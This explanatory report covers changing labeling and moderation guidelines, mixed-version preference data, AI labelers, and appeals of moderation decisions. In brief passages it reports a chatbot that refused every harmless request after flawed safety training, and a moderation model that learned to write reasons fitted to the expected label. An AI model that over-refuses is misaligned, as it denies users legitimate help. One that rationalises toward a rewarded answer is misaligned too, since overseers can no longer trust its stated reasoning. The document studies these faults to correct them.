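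Changes were easy to miss. Facebook used an internal email to reverse its decision on the image about transgender identities, so anyone relying on the May training manual would have continued to leave the image up.

The list of changes was a good idea because it showed moderators what was new, but it couldn't show which version each past decision followed. Until 2017, Facebook didn't record why moderators deleted posts, so it would have struggled to find the deletions that a rule change affected.

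Moderators in Phoenix had to reconcile what Newton calls several "sources of truth":

1. Facebook's community guidelines, in a public version and a longer internal one.
2. "Known Questions", the document of extra guidance on difficult points.
3. Moderators' discussions among themselves.
4. Facebook's internal tools for distributing information, especially Workplace, a version of Facebook for businesses.

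Official policy changes usually arrived every other Wednesday, but guidance on developing issues came almost daily, often as Workplace posts. Workplace ranked posts by engagement, so an old instruction could appear above the one that replaced it. After the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers would tell moderators to remove a video, then post a few hours later that they should leave it up. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed.

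Six people are too few to show how often this happened across Facebook's sites, but they describe the same fault, which careful reading wouldn't have fixed. The fault also made the accuracy score less meaningful, because if a moderator followed the earlier post and the auditor followed the later one, the auditor would record an error. Diana, a former moderator, complained that the confusion was "messing up our numbers".

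Some changes also left their scope unclear. "I hate all men" had always broken Facebook's rules, but in January 2019 the company told moderators to take recent romantic upheaval into account, so "I just broke up with my boyfriend, and I hate all men" became acceptable. A moderator who then saw "My boss just fired me, and I hate all men" would need to know why Facebook had made the exception. If the reason was that people in distress say things they don't mean, the exception might also apply to someone who had just been fired.

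### Changes to labeling guidelines

OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers also revised their instructions during the project, as they gave raters feedback, found confusing passages and learned what they wanted to measure. They changed the extra questions raters answered about each prompt, so some prompts lack answers to some questions.

The most important change to the instructions was the one described earlier, from prioritizing helpfulness in the training data to prioritizing truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A low score in those evaluations could therefore mean either that training had failed or that it had successfully taught the earlier priorities. The two sets of judgements also look alike because both rank responses to a prompt, so anyone who later combined them without noting which instructions applied would be mixing two policies.

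Two years later, Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI described the wider problem in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They write that safety labels can go out of date as guidelines evolve, and that correcting them often means relabeling or collecting new data, which is slow and expensive. They audited a sample of labels every week to find gaps in their instructions. For example, they had asked annotators to collect "diverse" responses, and had to keep explaining what they meant as the work went on.

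One GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that guidelines changed too quickly for people to apply them consistently. When another rater started, she had 30 minutes per task to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Six months later, she had 15 minutes. Halving the time could change the labels even if the guidelines stayed the same, because raters would catch fewer factual errors.

In April 2025 GlobalLogic gave its raters new guidelines, which The Guardian has seen. An AI model that repeated hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, violence, gore or lies no longer committed a safety violation, provided it had not generated the content itself. Rachael Sawyer, a rater, dated the change to February. She said the model could not use racial slurs at all before then, but could afterwards repeat a slur that the user had typed.

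Google replied that its AI policies on hate speech had not changed. Bansal points out that in December 2024 Google had added a clause to its prohibited use policy for generative AI. The clause allows exceptions, for instance in art and education, if the content's benefit to the public is much greater than its harm.

Google and Sawyer could both be right, since a company can keep its hate speech policy and still change what it asks raters to penalise. But the April guideline's test for raters depended on who had introduced the offensive words, while the December clause depends on whether the benefits outweigh the harm. A user who types a slur and asks for it back in capital letters passes the raters' test even though no one benefits, and a history teacher who asks for authentic propaganda slogans may fail it despite the benefit.

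Google also says such ratings don't directly affect its models, so the change may never have affected any reward data. A developer that did train on such labels couldn't use the date of its public policy to tell which rules they followed, because labels from January and May 2025 could follow opposite rules while the company's stated position on hate speech stayed the same.

### Standards that shift during grading

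People who write their own criteria also revise them as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study in which nine practitioners graded a language model's outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The model had to find up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, in a tweet and write a sentence about each. Five practitioners added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, or reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any output that included an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

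The researchers call this "criteria drift". They suggest regrading earlier outputs after a change, as teachers do when common mistakes lead them to revise a marking scheme. They doubt that criteria ever fully settle. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, even though they didn't think it was bad. Doing so would have raised their score on a consistency test.

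The participants had at most 40 minutes and were not applying anyone else's guideline, so the study is better evidence about people who write guidelines than about raters. A writer who has judged a few hundred real responses before issuing the first version will probably have fewer changes to make later. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the question of how much of this drift is a real change of standard and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. If it is mostly a reaction, the criteria may shift again when people judge the next chatbot's outputs.

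In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested whether experts' standards change. They had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. One idea appeared in both rounds, but the researchers didn't know it would return. Its average score out of ten rose by 0.44 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the average standard may not have moved. Individual scores were much less stable, and a person's score had to change by about 4.4 points before the team could be confident the change was real.

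The study is thus stronger evidence of inconsistency than of the drift named in its title. The team also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings and had it choose ideas for the second. The system's apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's scores. This correction was sensible but imprecise because it relied on a single idea, and it could have hidden a real improvement of half a point. A labeling project should repeat hundreds of items to make the correction more precise.

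Time between labels may also reduce agreement. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that annotators agreed less in batches where they labeled the same tweets further apart in time. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh. The annotators' standards could have drifted, but the later batches also coincided with university deadlines, so hurried work could explain the lower agreement equally well.

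### What a mixture of versions teaches

Suppose version 1 of a guideline bans slurs entirely, and version 2 allows the chatbot to repeat a slur that the user supplied. Raters compare *Describe*, the summary that mentions the slur without printing it, with *Quote*, which prints it. Under version 1, 90% prefer *Describe*. Under version 2, only 20% do. If 60% of the labels come from version 1 and 40% from version 2, the share preferring *Describe* is:

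0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

| Labels used | Share preferring *Describe* | Gap the reward model learns | How often two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 only | 90% | 2.20 | 82% |
| Version 2 only | 20% | −1.39 | 68% |
| Both, mixed 60–40 | 62% | 0.49 | 53% |

The reward model learns almost no preference, which matches neither version. The mixed labels also look like the result of an unclear rule, because raters agree barely more often than they would by chance. A manager who didn't know about the two versions might rewrite the guideline, creating a third version.

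Collecting more labels under version 2 is an expensive way to lower the pooled share. If the project has 6,000 labels of this kind from version 1 and 4,000 from version 2, it needs another 74,000 from version 2 to bring the share down to 25%. Dropping the 6,000 old labels immediately lowers the share to 20%.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, analyse the general problem of hidden context, their term for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. One of their examples is the date of the comparison. They prove that, given enough data, standard training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average chance of winning against the others.

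This can put a response first that no version of the guideline puts first. Suppose an old medical guideline favours caution, a new one favours usefulness, and half the labels come from each. Raters rank four answers to a question about a drug dose:

| Response | Rank under old version | Rank under new version | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only refers the user to a doctor | 1 | 4 | 50% |
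| States an exact dose | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Gives the usual range and suggests a doctor | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Rambles harmlessly | 3 | 3 | 33% |

The reward model will score the usual range highest. That may be a reasonable compromise, but nobody chose it, and a different answer could score highest with a different mix of labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested real labels made under two instructions. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response in one half and the more harmless one in the other. The researchers compared reward models trained on each half and on both, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52.4% for the model trained on the helpfulness half, 3.7% for the one trained on the harmlessness half, and 25.1%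 for the one trained on both. A change of priorities like InstructGPT's would create the same kind of mixture, although the labels in this test differ in their instructions rather than their dates.

Their own method has the reward model estimate a range of scores for each response, and it detected that something was missing from the combined data. Developers can also train separate models and combine them deliberately, but they then have to know which instruction each label followed. They can track this by adding a version number to every label, which takes almost no extra work.

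### Introducing a new version

A developer that wants to keep its versions apart can follow five steps:

1. Keep one authoritative text.
2. Attach a version number and date to every label.
3. Give a reason for each change.
4. Have raters label a fixed test set under both the old and new rules.
5. Decide whether to keep, relabel or discard the old data.

When the guideline is the only authoritative text, a chat message or slide deck has no force until the guideline's owner adds its content. This causes delays, and Facebook's moderators couldn't wait for an update that came every other Wednesday to learn what to do with a video of a shooting. Urgent rulings therefore need a place in the same document, where each new ruling visibly replaces the previous one.

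Labeling software can add the version number to each label automatically, but it must record the version the rater used, which may not be the newest. Auditors have to judge each label by that version. The guidelines' owner also has to update the gold items when a rule changes, or a rater who correctly follows the new rule will fail a test based on the old one. The date of each label is useful too, because raters' judgments can drift while the version stays the same.

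Writing down the reason for a change takes the author a few minutes. Raters can then apply the change to cases it doesn't mention, and whoever reviews the old data can work out which labels it affects. A note like "Clarified the section on slurs" is little help with either task. If the note is "Version 1 led raters to prefer refusals when users asked for translations of hateful texts", the reviewer knows what to search for.

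The test set shows whether a change had the effect its author wanted. Before the new version takes effect, the developer assigns raters at random to the old or new text, because people who have learned the new rule can't easily forget it. Suppose raters first labeled the set in March and the change comes in September. The results might look like this:

| Labels compared | Pairs where the majority's choice differs | Possible causes |
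|---|---|---|
| Version 1 in March, two groups of raters | 6% | Ordinary noise |
| Version 1 in March and version 1 in September | 10% | Noise and changed interpretation |
| Version 1 and version 2, both in September | 24% | Noise and the new text |

Without the two September groups, the developer would attribute any change since March to the new text. The pairs stay the same throughout, so new items can't explain any of the differences. Without the baseline, the developer could mistake noise for an effect. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes annotators who scored texts for subjectivity a second time. Some scores changed even for texts the annotators had originally scored similarly. Most of these changes were no more than 25 points, and the team treated a gap of over 50 points as high.

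With 400 pairs and five raters per pair, the two September groups make 4,000 comparisons, which take about 333 hours at five minutes each. Testing 20 changes separately in five months, Facebook's pace, would take over 6,600 hours, so it makes sense to save non-urgent changes and test them together. The pairs must also include enough cases that the changes affect. If only 2% of the 400 pairs involve slurs, only eight pairs test a new rule on slurs.

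### Keeping, relabeling or discarding old labels

A revision that seems narrow can change many labels. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu. Twenty expert moderators assigned each post to one of four risk levels. A revised policy based on four exemption rules then changed the labels of 10,000 posts, or 20%.

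After the change, average precision, the share of labels that were correct, fell from 77.2% to 65.1% for a model the team had fine-tuned to classify the posts. It fell only from 84.6% to 82.9% for the team's own system, which classifies a new post by a vote among the current labels of up to 16 similar past cases. The team could therefore adapt the system by correcting the labels of the affected cases. The comparison favours this system, because its library received the new labels while the fine-tuned model apparently did not, but it still shows how much outdated labels can reduce precision. The team also recorded whether an exemption applied to each post and kept both sets of labels, which makes the affected cases easy to find.

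Most preference datasets have no such record, so a project has to search to find the labels that a change affects. Suppose a change affects 20,000 of a project's 100,000 labels. At five minutes each, relabeling everything takes about 8,300 hours. If a search instead picks out 30,000 labels, including 18,000 of the affected ones, relabeling those takes 2,500 hours.

The 2,000 missed labels are only 2% of the dataset, but they may be a tenth of the labels from which the reward model learns about one subject. In the slur example, if a tenth of the labels still follow version 1, 27% of the total favour *Describe* instead of 20%, so the learned gap shrinks from −1.39 to −0.99.

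Mu and colleagues found a more extreme case of a small share of labels causing a serious problem. Safety data made up about 1% of their reward data, but it had too few examples of raters ranking refusals of harmless requests low, and the resulting chatbot refused every harmless request in their tests. The cause was incomplete instructions, not mixed versions. They fixed the data without collecting the labels again by replacing one of the poorer responses to each harmless request with a refusal from a list of about 50. In a separate experiment, a reward model trained on outdated safety data also produced a chatbot that refused too much.

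Old labels can stay useful if the model is given the rules they follow. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small language model that labels content according to whatever policy it is given. For each of seven subjects, its developers wrote five policies of differing strictness and built a separate set of labels for each policy. The labels deliberately contradict one another, so the model has to use the policy to label content correctly. A reward model could be given the guideline's text in the same way, though *CoPE* labels single pieces of content and doesn't show how well this would work for comparisons.

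| Decision | When it makes sense | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | The test set shows no more change than ordinary noise | Any affected labels that the test missed keep teaching the old rule |
| Relabel | The change affects many pairs, and the subject has little other data | Rater time, delay and errors in the search |
| Discard | The new rule reverses the old one, and new labels are plentiful | The reward model has less to learn from, perhaps on a difficult subject |
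| Keep, with the guideline's text as an input | Several versions have plenty of labels | A more complicated model, which may learn little about a version with few labels |

A rewrite as broad as OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec could require this decision on many subjects at once. AI labelers can make relabeling much cheaper. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward models trained on HH-RLHF mostly did better on safety tests when an AI had relabeled the data under new rules.

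Even perfect relabeling corrects only the labels, not the old responses they apply to. If the new chatbot no longer refuses to summarise the tribunal ruling but invents details of it, a thousand corrected comparisons between *Quote* and *Refuse* won't train the reward model to penalise the inventions. Part of the relabeling budget should therefore pay for comparisons between the current chatbot's responses.

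## Using AI models to apply the guidelines

Developers can also give the guideline to a language model and have it judge the pairs. For each comparison, software assembles a prompt with four parts:

1. the labeling guideline
2. a few pairs that people have already judged, with their answers
3. a user's request and two responses to it
4. an instruction to name the better response

The model picks one response, often after some written reasoning, and the software saves the choice as a preference label. Because the order of the responses can affect the model's choice, the software usually shuffles them. It can also ask one model the same question several times, or ask several models, and keep the most common answer. The reward model then learns from these labels as it would from human ones.

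### 40 million pairs and fewer than 20 people

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest projects of this kind. The team collected 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets, nearly all at least partly written by language models. Each pair already had a label, but many labels were unreliable, so the team tried to work out which ones to trust and eventually kept 26 million pairs.

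Fewer than 20 trained people did the human labeling, producing 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. The AI labelers used the same guideline, except that the team removed the sentences about using language models and, for models that couldn't browse, those about searching the web. The team also gave the AI labelers up to eight similar pairs that people had judged.

Each pair also came with notes, including how controversial the choice was and a short guideline for that pair alone. Language models wrote these notes, so they supplied some of the rules as well as applying them. People who checked a sample of 500 rated the short guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average.

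The work had two stages:

1. People judged some pairs and AI labelers judged many more. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels, tested it on the human ones, and looked for new pairs similar to those it got wrong. An error brought in eight new pairs. If the model gave the right answer a probability p above 0.5, it brought in 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a confident 0.9 brought in only one. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.
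2. Reward models checked the remaining tens of millions of labels without human help. Where the best reward model disagreed with a label, AI labelers decided.

The best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The previous best open model, nearly nine times its size, averaged 73.8.

Human judgment accounted for much of the improvement. In an experiment on the first round, AI labelers working without human examples raised the reward model's score by 0.1 points, while human labeling raised it by 2.3. Giving the AI labelers similar pairs that humans had judged added 0.9 points.

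People also needed guidance. In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance. They improved it by 1.1 points when they had the notes, and by 3.2 points when they had the full guideline, search engines and AI assistants.

The team also compared several ways of labeling with its human-verified answers:

| Who labels | Agreement on objective questions | Agreement on subjective questions |
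|---|---|---|
| AI models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-judged pairs in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

The 93% is an imperfect measure of accuracy. The people who set the reference answers had used AI tools under the same guideline, so the test favours methods that resemble theirs. They also discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which response was better, so the test contains few of the cases a guideline's owner would most want to check.

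Liu, Zeng and colleagues conclude that fully automatic labeling did not work well enough. That finding may not last, because the first round relied on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the team couldn't afford to use the best reasoning models of the time at scale.

### Models that read the moderation policy

Platforms trained their older detection tools on past removals rather than on the rules, but they can include the rules in a language model's prompt. Meta's policy has 26,298 words, including 21,288 words of enforcement details, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*. That fits in a prompt, though it is too long for a moderator to reread for each post.

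On randomly chosen Bluesky posts, models given the policy scored an F1 of 0.60, nearly three times the score of Bluesky's own system. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged posts that break a rule, with recall, the share of violations that the system finds. If both are 0.60, four in ten flagged posts break no rule and four in ten violations are missed. The models were therefore still not good enough to work alone.

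Meta has also trained models to apply its policies. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) put the policy, the post and details of the account into a prompt. The model worked through the policy step by step before deciding whether the post violated it. They tested this on three tasks from Meta's platforms, which they don't name.

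Such a model is usually trained to imitate labelled examples. Meta's researchers compared this with reinforcement learning, which here rewards the model for reaching the correct answer. Reinforcement learning with a few hundred examples often matched or beat imitation with tens of thousands. Needing fewer examples saves a great deal of expert time. At Meta, policy staff first label a few hundred examples to set the standard, and expert reviewers then need a couple of months of training before they produce a few hundred labels a week.

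Rewarding only the final answer shortened the model's explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the model increasingly wrote reasons to fit the expected label. The researchers then also rewarded format, suitable length and reasoning that followed the policy, using another language model or human annotations to check the reasoning. On one task this raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61, although the margins of error overlap. Precision was still only 0.54, so nearly half the flagged posts broke no rule.

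Another experiment with the same task and base model gives an F1 of 0.87, so the scores depend heavily on the set-up and are a poor guide to how Meta's live system performs. The paper also says that such models can exceed average human performance, but it compares training methods and reports no score for human reviewers.

### Meta's replacement of moderators

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was introducing more advanced AI moderation. By June, AI was doing half of its content review, according to an Axios report cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Meta aims to have AI do more than 90% of the review for certain formats by the end of the year.

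RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta first used Google's Gemini and then switched to its own model, trained on human moderators' decisions. A model trained this way also learns the moderators' mistakes. If Meta keeps reducing the number of moderators, it will have fewer new decisions to train the model on when a policy changes.

In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that some review teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees also described AI systems removing acceptable posts and missing nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes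 than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose human moderators make 90 mistakes in English and 10 in a smaller language. If AI makes 67 and 20 instead, total mistakes fall by 13%, but those in the smaller language double. Meta's average doesn't rule this out, and a few employees' accounts aren't enough to establish how common the problem is. Error rates for each language, checked by people who speak it, would be much more informative.

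### Five models and 56 rules

AI labelers can also disagree about what a rule means. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studied 56 rules from the list of principles that Anthropic published for its chatbot Claude in 2023. The researchers rewrote each rule as a requirement, such as "Your response must demonstrate caution and conservative judgment." Five open models then judged whether chatbot responses in 1,000 real conversations complied, answering only yes or no, with a confidence score.

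For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. Disagreement was most common for a rule requiring a response to "clearly recognize" a right to universal equality and fair treatment, occurring in 94% of conversations. The rate was 86% for a rule about showing a desire solely for humanity's benefit, but only 24% for opposing torture and cruelty and 21% for respecting freedom of thought and religion.

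Some of this disagreement probably comes from asking whether a response followed a rule that hardly applies to it. A pancake recipe doesn't violate anyone's right to equality, but it doesn't clearly recognise that right either. Anthropic's original principles were questions about which of two responses did *more* to support a value, and these may cause less disagreement. The percentages are therefore better evidence about yes-or-no rules than about preference labels.

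The researchers next tried telling the models how to interpret the rules. They adapted 12 instructions from principles that American judges use to read statutes. One said to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, and another to follow the rule's purpose. They tested the instructions on the five rules that had divided the panel most, using 5,000 conversations, and measured disagreement as entropy:

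D = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of models giving each answer. D is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 for a four-to-one split, and 0.97 for a three-to-two split.

| The response must… | Average D without guidance | Average D with the best guidance | Most effective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality and fair treatment | 0.81 | 0.55 | Treat any list in the rule as complete |
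| show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | Assume that every word adds something |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | Treat any list in the rule as complete |
| minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | Follow the purpose, or read the parts as compatible |
| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | Read the parts as compatible |

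The best instruction reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third, but which instruction worked best varied by rule, and the researchers identified it only after trying all 12. Some instructions slightly increased disagreement. For example, telling the models to follow the purpose of the human-control rule raised D from 0.64 to 0.66. Even after D for the equality rule fell to 0.55, the panel still split in more than half the conversations.

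Rewriting the rules had a larger effect. The researchers chose five rules that one model, Qwen2.5-32B, applied differently depending on which of the 12 instructions it received. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones that reduced the differences. One rule changed from "must discourage and oppose" torture to "must not promote or condone" it, and D fell from 0.265 to 0.027. The pancake recipe now passes easily, and so does a neutral description of a torturer's methods, which the original wording might have ruled out.

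Seven people checked whether the new wordings kept the original meaning. Most accepted this change, but they rejected another that turned "minimize long-term risks for humanity" into a requirement for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Judges can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, but as He and colleagues acknowledge, reducing disagreement doesn't ensure that a rule does what its author intended.

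### When every judge makes the same mistake

The equality rule also shows that one model's consistency can be misleading. The panel disagreed about this rule more than any other, yet Qwen2.5-32B's judgments on it were among the most consistent across the different instructions. A developer that used only Qwen would have seen almost no sign that the rule was ambiguous.

AI models that apply a clear but mistaken rule pose the same risk as human raters who do. Their labels agree almost perfectly, so the reward model learns to score the worse response much higher than the better one.

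Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently. The chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If all five make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Real panels probably fall in between. In the last row below, a shared misreading makes every judge wrong on the same 15% of pairs, and their other errors are independent.

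| How five 80%-accurate judges err | Majority is right | Unanimous verdict is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 94% | 99.9% |
| Always together | 80% | 80% |
| Together on 15% of pairs, otherwise independently | 85% | 81% |

If the models' errors are independent, the developer can safely accept unanimous labels and have people review only the items on which the models disagree. But if the models share a misreading that affects 15% of items, nearly a fifth of the unanimous labels are wrong, and that review will miss them.

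Meta's study illustrates how consistently a model can repeat its errors. On one task, a single answer from the trained model was correct 82% of the time, and a vote among 32 answers was correct 83% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have been correct more than 99.9% of the time. In another experiment, an untrained model gave six answers for each of 677 examples, and all six were wrong for 76 of them.

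Those are repeated answers from one model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues combined models from different developers because such models should share fewer errors, but the models may still share some biases. When the narrow and broad readings of a rule gave opposite verdicts, all five of He and colleagues' models tended towards the broad reading. If a guideline author intended the narrow reading, combining these models would do little to correct the mistake.

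### Faster relabeling and cheaper tests

AI labelers are most useful when a rule changes. At the Skywork team's pace, people would need 33 to 50 weeks to relabel 100,000 pairs, at a cost of $10,000 to $70,000. Software can send the same pairs to many copies of a model at once and finish far sooner. Lu and colleagues used 100,000 annotated examples to train the part of their case-based moderation system that summarises posts, and left that part unchanged through later policy updates.

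An author can also test a draft rule before any rater sees it. A model can judge the same pair under the old text and the new one in separate prompts, so the test doesn't need two groups of raters. The author can read the pairs where the answer changed and check whether the new rule was meant to change them. Trying the draft on models from several developers may reveal an interpretation the author missed.

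However, the labeler is another source of version drift. Labels can change if the developer replaces it with a newer model, so each label also needs a record of the model and the full prompt, including any examples. Before switching, the developer can run both models on the same test set.

### What people still have to decide

Someone has to set the correct answers for gold items, because a model's own answers can't show where it misread the guidelines. Ideally, people should set at least some of these answers before seeing any AI output. The Skywork team's annotators often consulted AI assistants, which helped with facts and code but could also have introduced an assistant's mistakes into the answer key. The gold items should include pairs on which all the AI labelers agree.

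People also have to rule on cases that the guideline doesn't settle, so the AI labeler needs a way to refer those cases to them. If the prompt allows only "1" or "2", the model will pick one, so the prompt should also allow "unclear under the guideline". The model's confidence is a weak substitute for that option. Meta's researchers found that the probabilities behind the model's answers were almost always close to 0 or 1, because the model had usually reached a conclusion in its written reasoning before answering.

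They improved this on one task by having the model answer, check specific facts about the post, and then answer again. With the threshold set so that 90% of flags were correct, the model caught 59% of violations, up from 5%. Better scores help identify doubtful cases, but staff still have to be available to handle them. One Meta employee told The Guardian that they had repeatedly tried to reach certain teams about a problem and then learned that those teams no longer existed.

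Judgments about contested values are the hardest part to delegate to an AI labeler. The labeler can apply a policy that the company has chosen, acting in Coyne's terms as an extension of the company. It can also predict what a community would find offensive, but somebody has to ask the community to check the prediction, and the labeler has no authority to settle the question on the community's behalf.

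The Skywork team's models rated about 26% of pairs as moderately or highly controversial, and the team prioritized the rest. The team acknowledges that its guidelines may miss minority preferences. A developer that follows this approach will get its most reliable labels where people already agree.

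## Handling appeals

In an appeal, someone affected by a decision asks for it to be reviewed. A moderator may want a score corrected because an auditor marked a correct decision wrong, a user may want a removed post restored, and a campaign group may want a rule reworded because it thinks the rule itself is unfair.

### Getting the point back

When a quality checker at Cognizant's Phoenix site marked a decision wrong, the moderator could ask the checker to reconsider. Newton reports that moderators called this "getting the point back". One point could determine whether a moderator met the 95% target, so they had good reason to contest every error.

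Cognizant then made appeals harder by requiring a subject matter expert to approve each one before the checker saw it. This may have filtered out hopeless appeals, but it also let another contractor block a good one. Moderators who had lost too many points could ask Facebook for a final decision, but Newton heard that Facebook had a backlog and sometimes didn't rule before the moderator lost the job. Cognizant could have prevented this by delaying dismissals until Facebook had ruled.

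Cognizant also barred moderators from lobbying checkers in person, but two former checkers said it happened regularly. One of them, Randy, said that moderators tried to intimidate him five or six times in a year and that he began bringing a concealed gun to work. His case may be extreme, but moderators knew which colleague could restore a lost point. An anonymous checker at another site would have been much harder to threaten.

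These appeals corrected only the mistakes that lowered moderators' scores, because moderators had no reason to complain when a checker wrongly approved a decision.

There is less public evidence about labeling contractors. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where companies and researchers buy small pieces of online work, a customer who rejects a finished task doesn't pay for it. The customer can later reverse the rejection, but Amazon leaves disputes to the customer and the worker. In 2023 The Washington Post interviewed 36 current and former workers for Remotasks, a labeling platform owned by Scale AI. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for work they had finished, and workers described few ways to challenge this. Scale AI replied that payment delays were extremely rare. The interviews don't show how common the problem was. They also concern pay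 more than quality scores, although on platforms that pay by the task, a rejected task immediately costs the worker money.

Preference raters most need a way to challenge gold items, because a wrong answer key penalises everyone who understood the guideline correctly. Suppose 120 raters fail a gold item, one of them appeals, and the guideline's owner agrees that the official answer was wrong. The developer should then correct the other 119 scores too, restore any accounts it closed because of the item, and check other gold items that rely on the same sentence of the guideline. A single appeal can do more good in preference labeling than in Phoenix, where each audit concerned one moderator's decision on one post.

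### When a user appeals

In December 2025, a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred both nipples, in line with Meta's rules. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body in Dublin, decided that Meta should restore the photo and limit it to adults. Meta restored it in March 2026.

The photographer was using the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines. It gives users two ways to challenge a moderation decision without going to court:

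- **Article 20** requires platforms to run a free internal complaint system. Qualified staff must supervise the reviews, so a platform can't leave them entirely to software.
- **Article 21** lets users take a dispute to a certified outside body. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform must engage with it in good faith.

Users can also challenge a platform's refusal to act on a report of illegal content, as the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains. For example, someone who reports a threat can appeal if it stays up. Most disputes, however, concern company policy. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms and conditions.

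Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads anywhere in the world can also appeal to the Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* records 558,235 appeals that year, a third more than in 2023, and 65 decisions. With about one decision for every 8,600 appeals, the Board mainly chooses cases that raise wider questions. Of the appeals, 33% came from the United States and Canada, 7% from Central and South Asia, and 3% from sub-Saharan Africa. These shares probably reflect who knows about the Board and has time to use it, as well as where Meta makes mistakes.

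*Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling* (Bell, 2026) reports that the Board raised "due process concerns" about account bans in June. On December 2, the Board took up another case, in which Meta had disabled an Instagram account whose name contained a racial slur and whose profile picture showed fascists and authoritarians from Romania's past (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026).

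### Who wins

The largest numbers come from the platforms' internal systems. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, added up the figures from reports that very large platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Outside bodies also publish figures. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) has the newest, while its *Transparency Report* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown for an earlier, overlapping year. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, add figures from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin.

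| Appeals | Period | Number | Result against the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaints, from the European Commission | First two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% |
| Internal complaints with known outcomes, from Maynard | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Outside disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, from the European Commission | January–June 2025 | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
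| Outside disputes decided, from Maynard | July–December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Disputes that Appeals Centre Europe decided after seeing the content | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Disputes that Appeals Centre Europe received | October 2025–September 2026 | 43,000 | Three-quarters of those where it could review the content |

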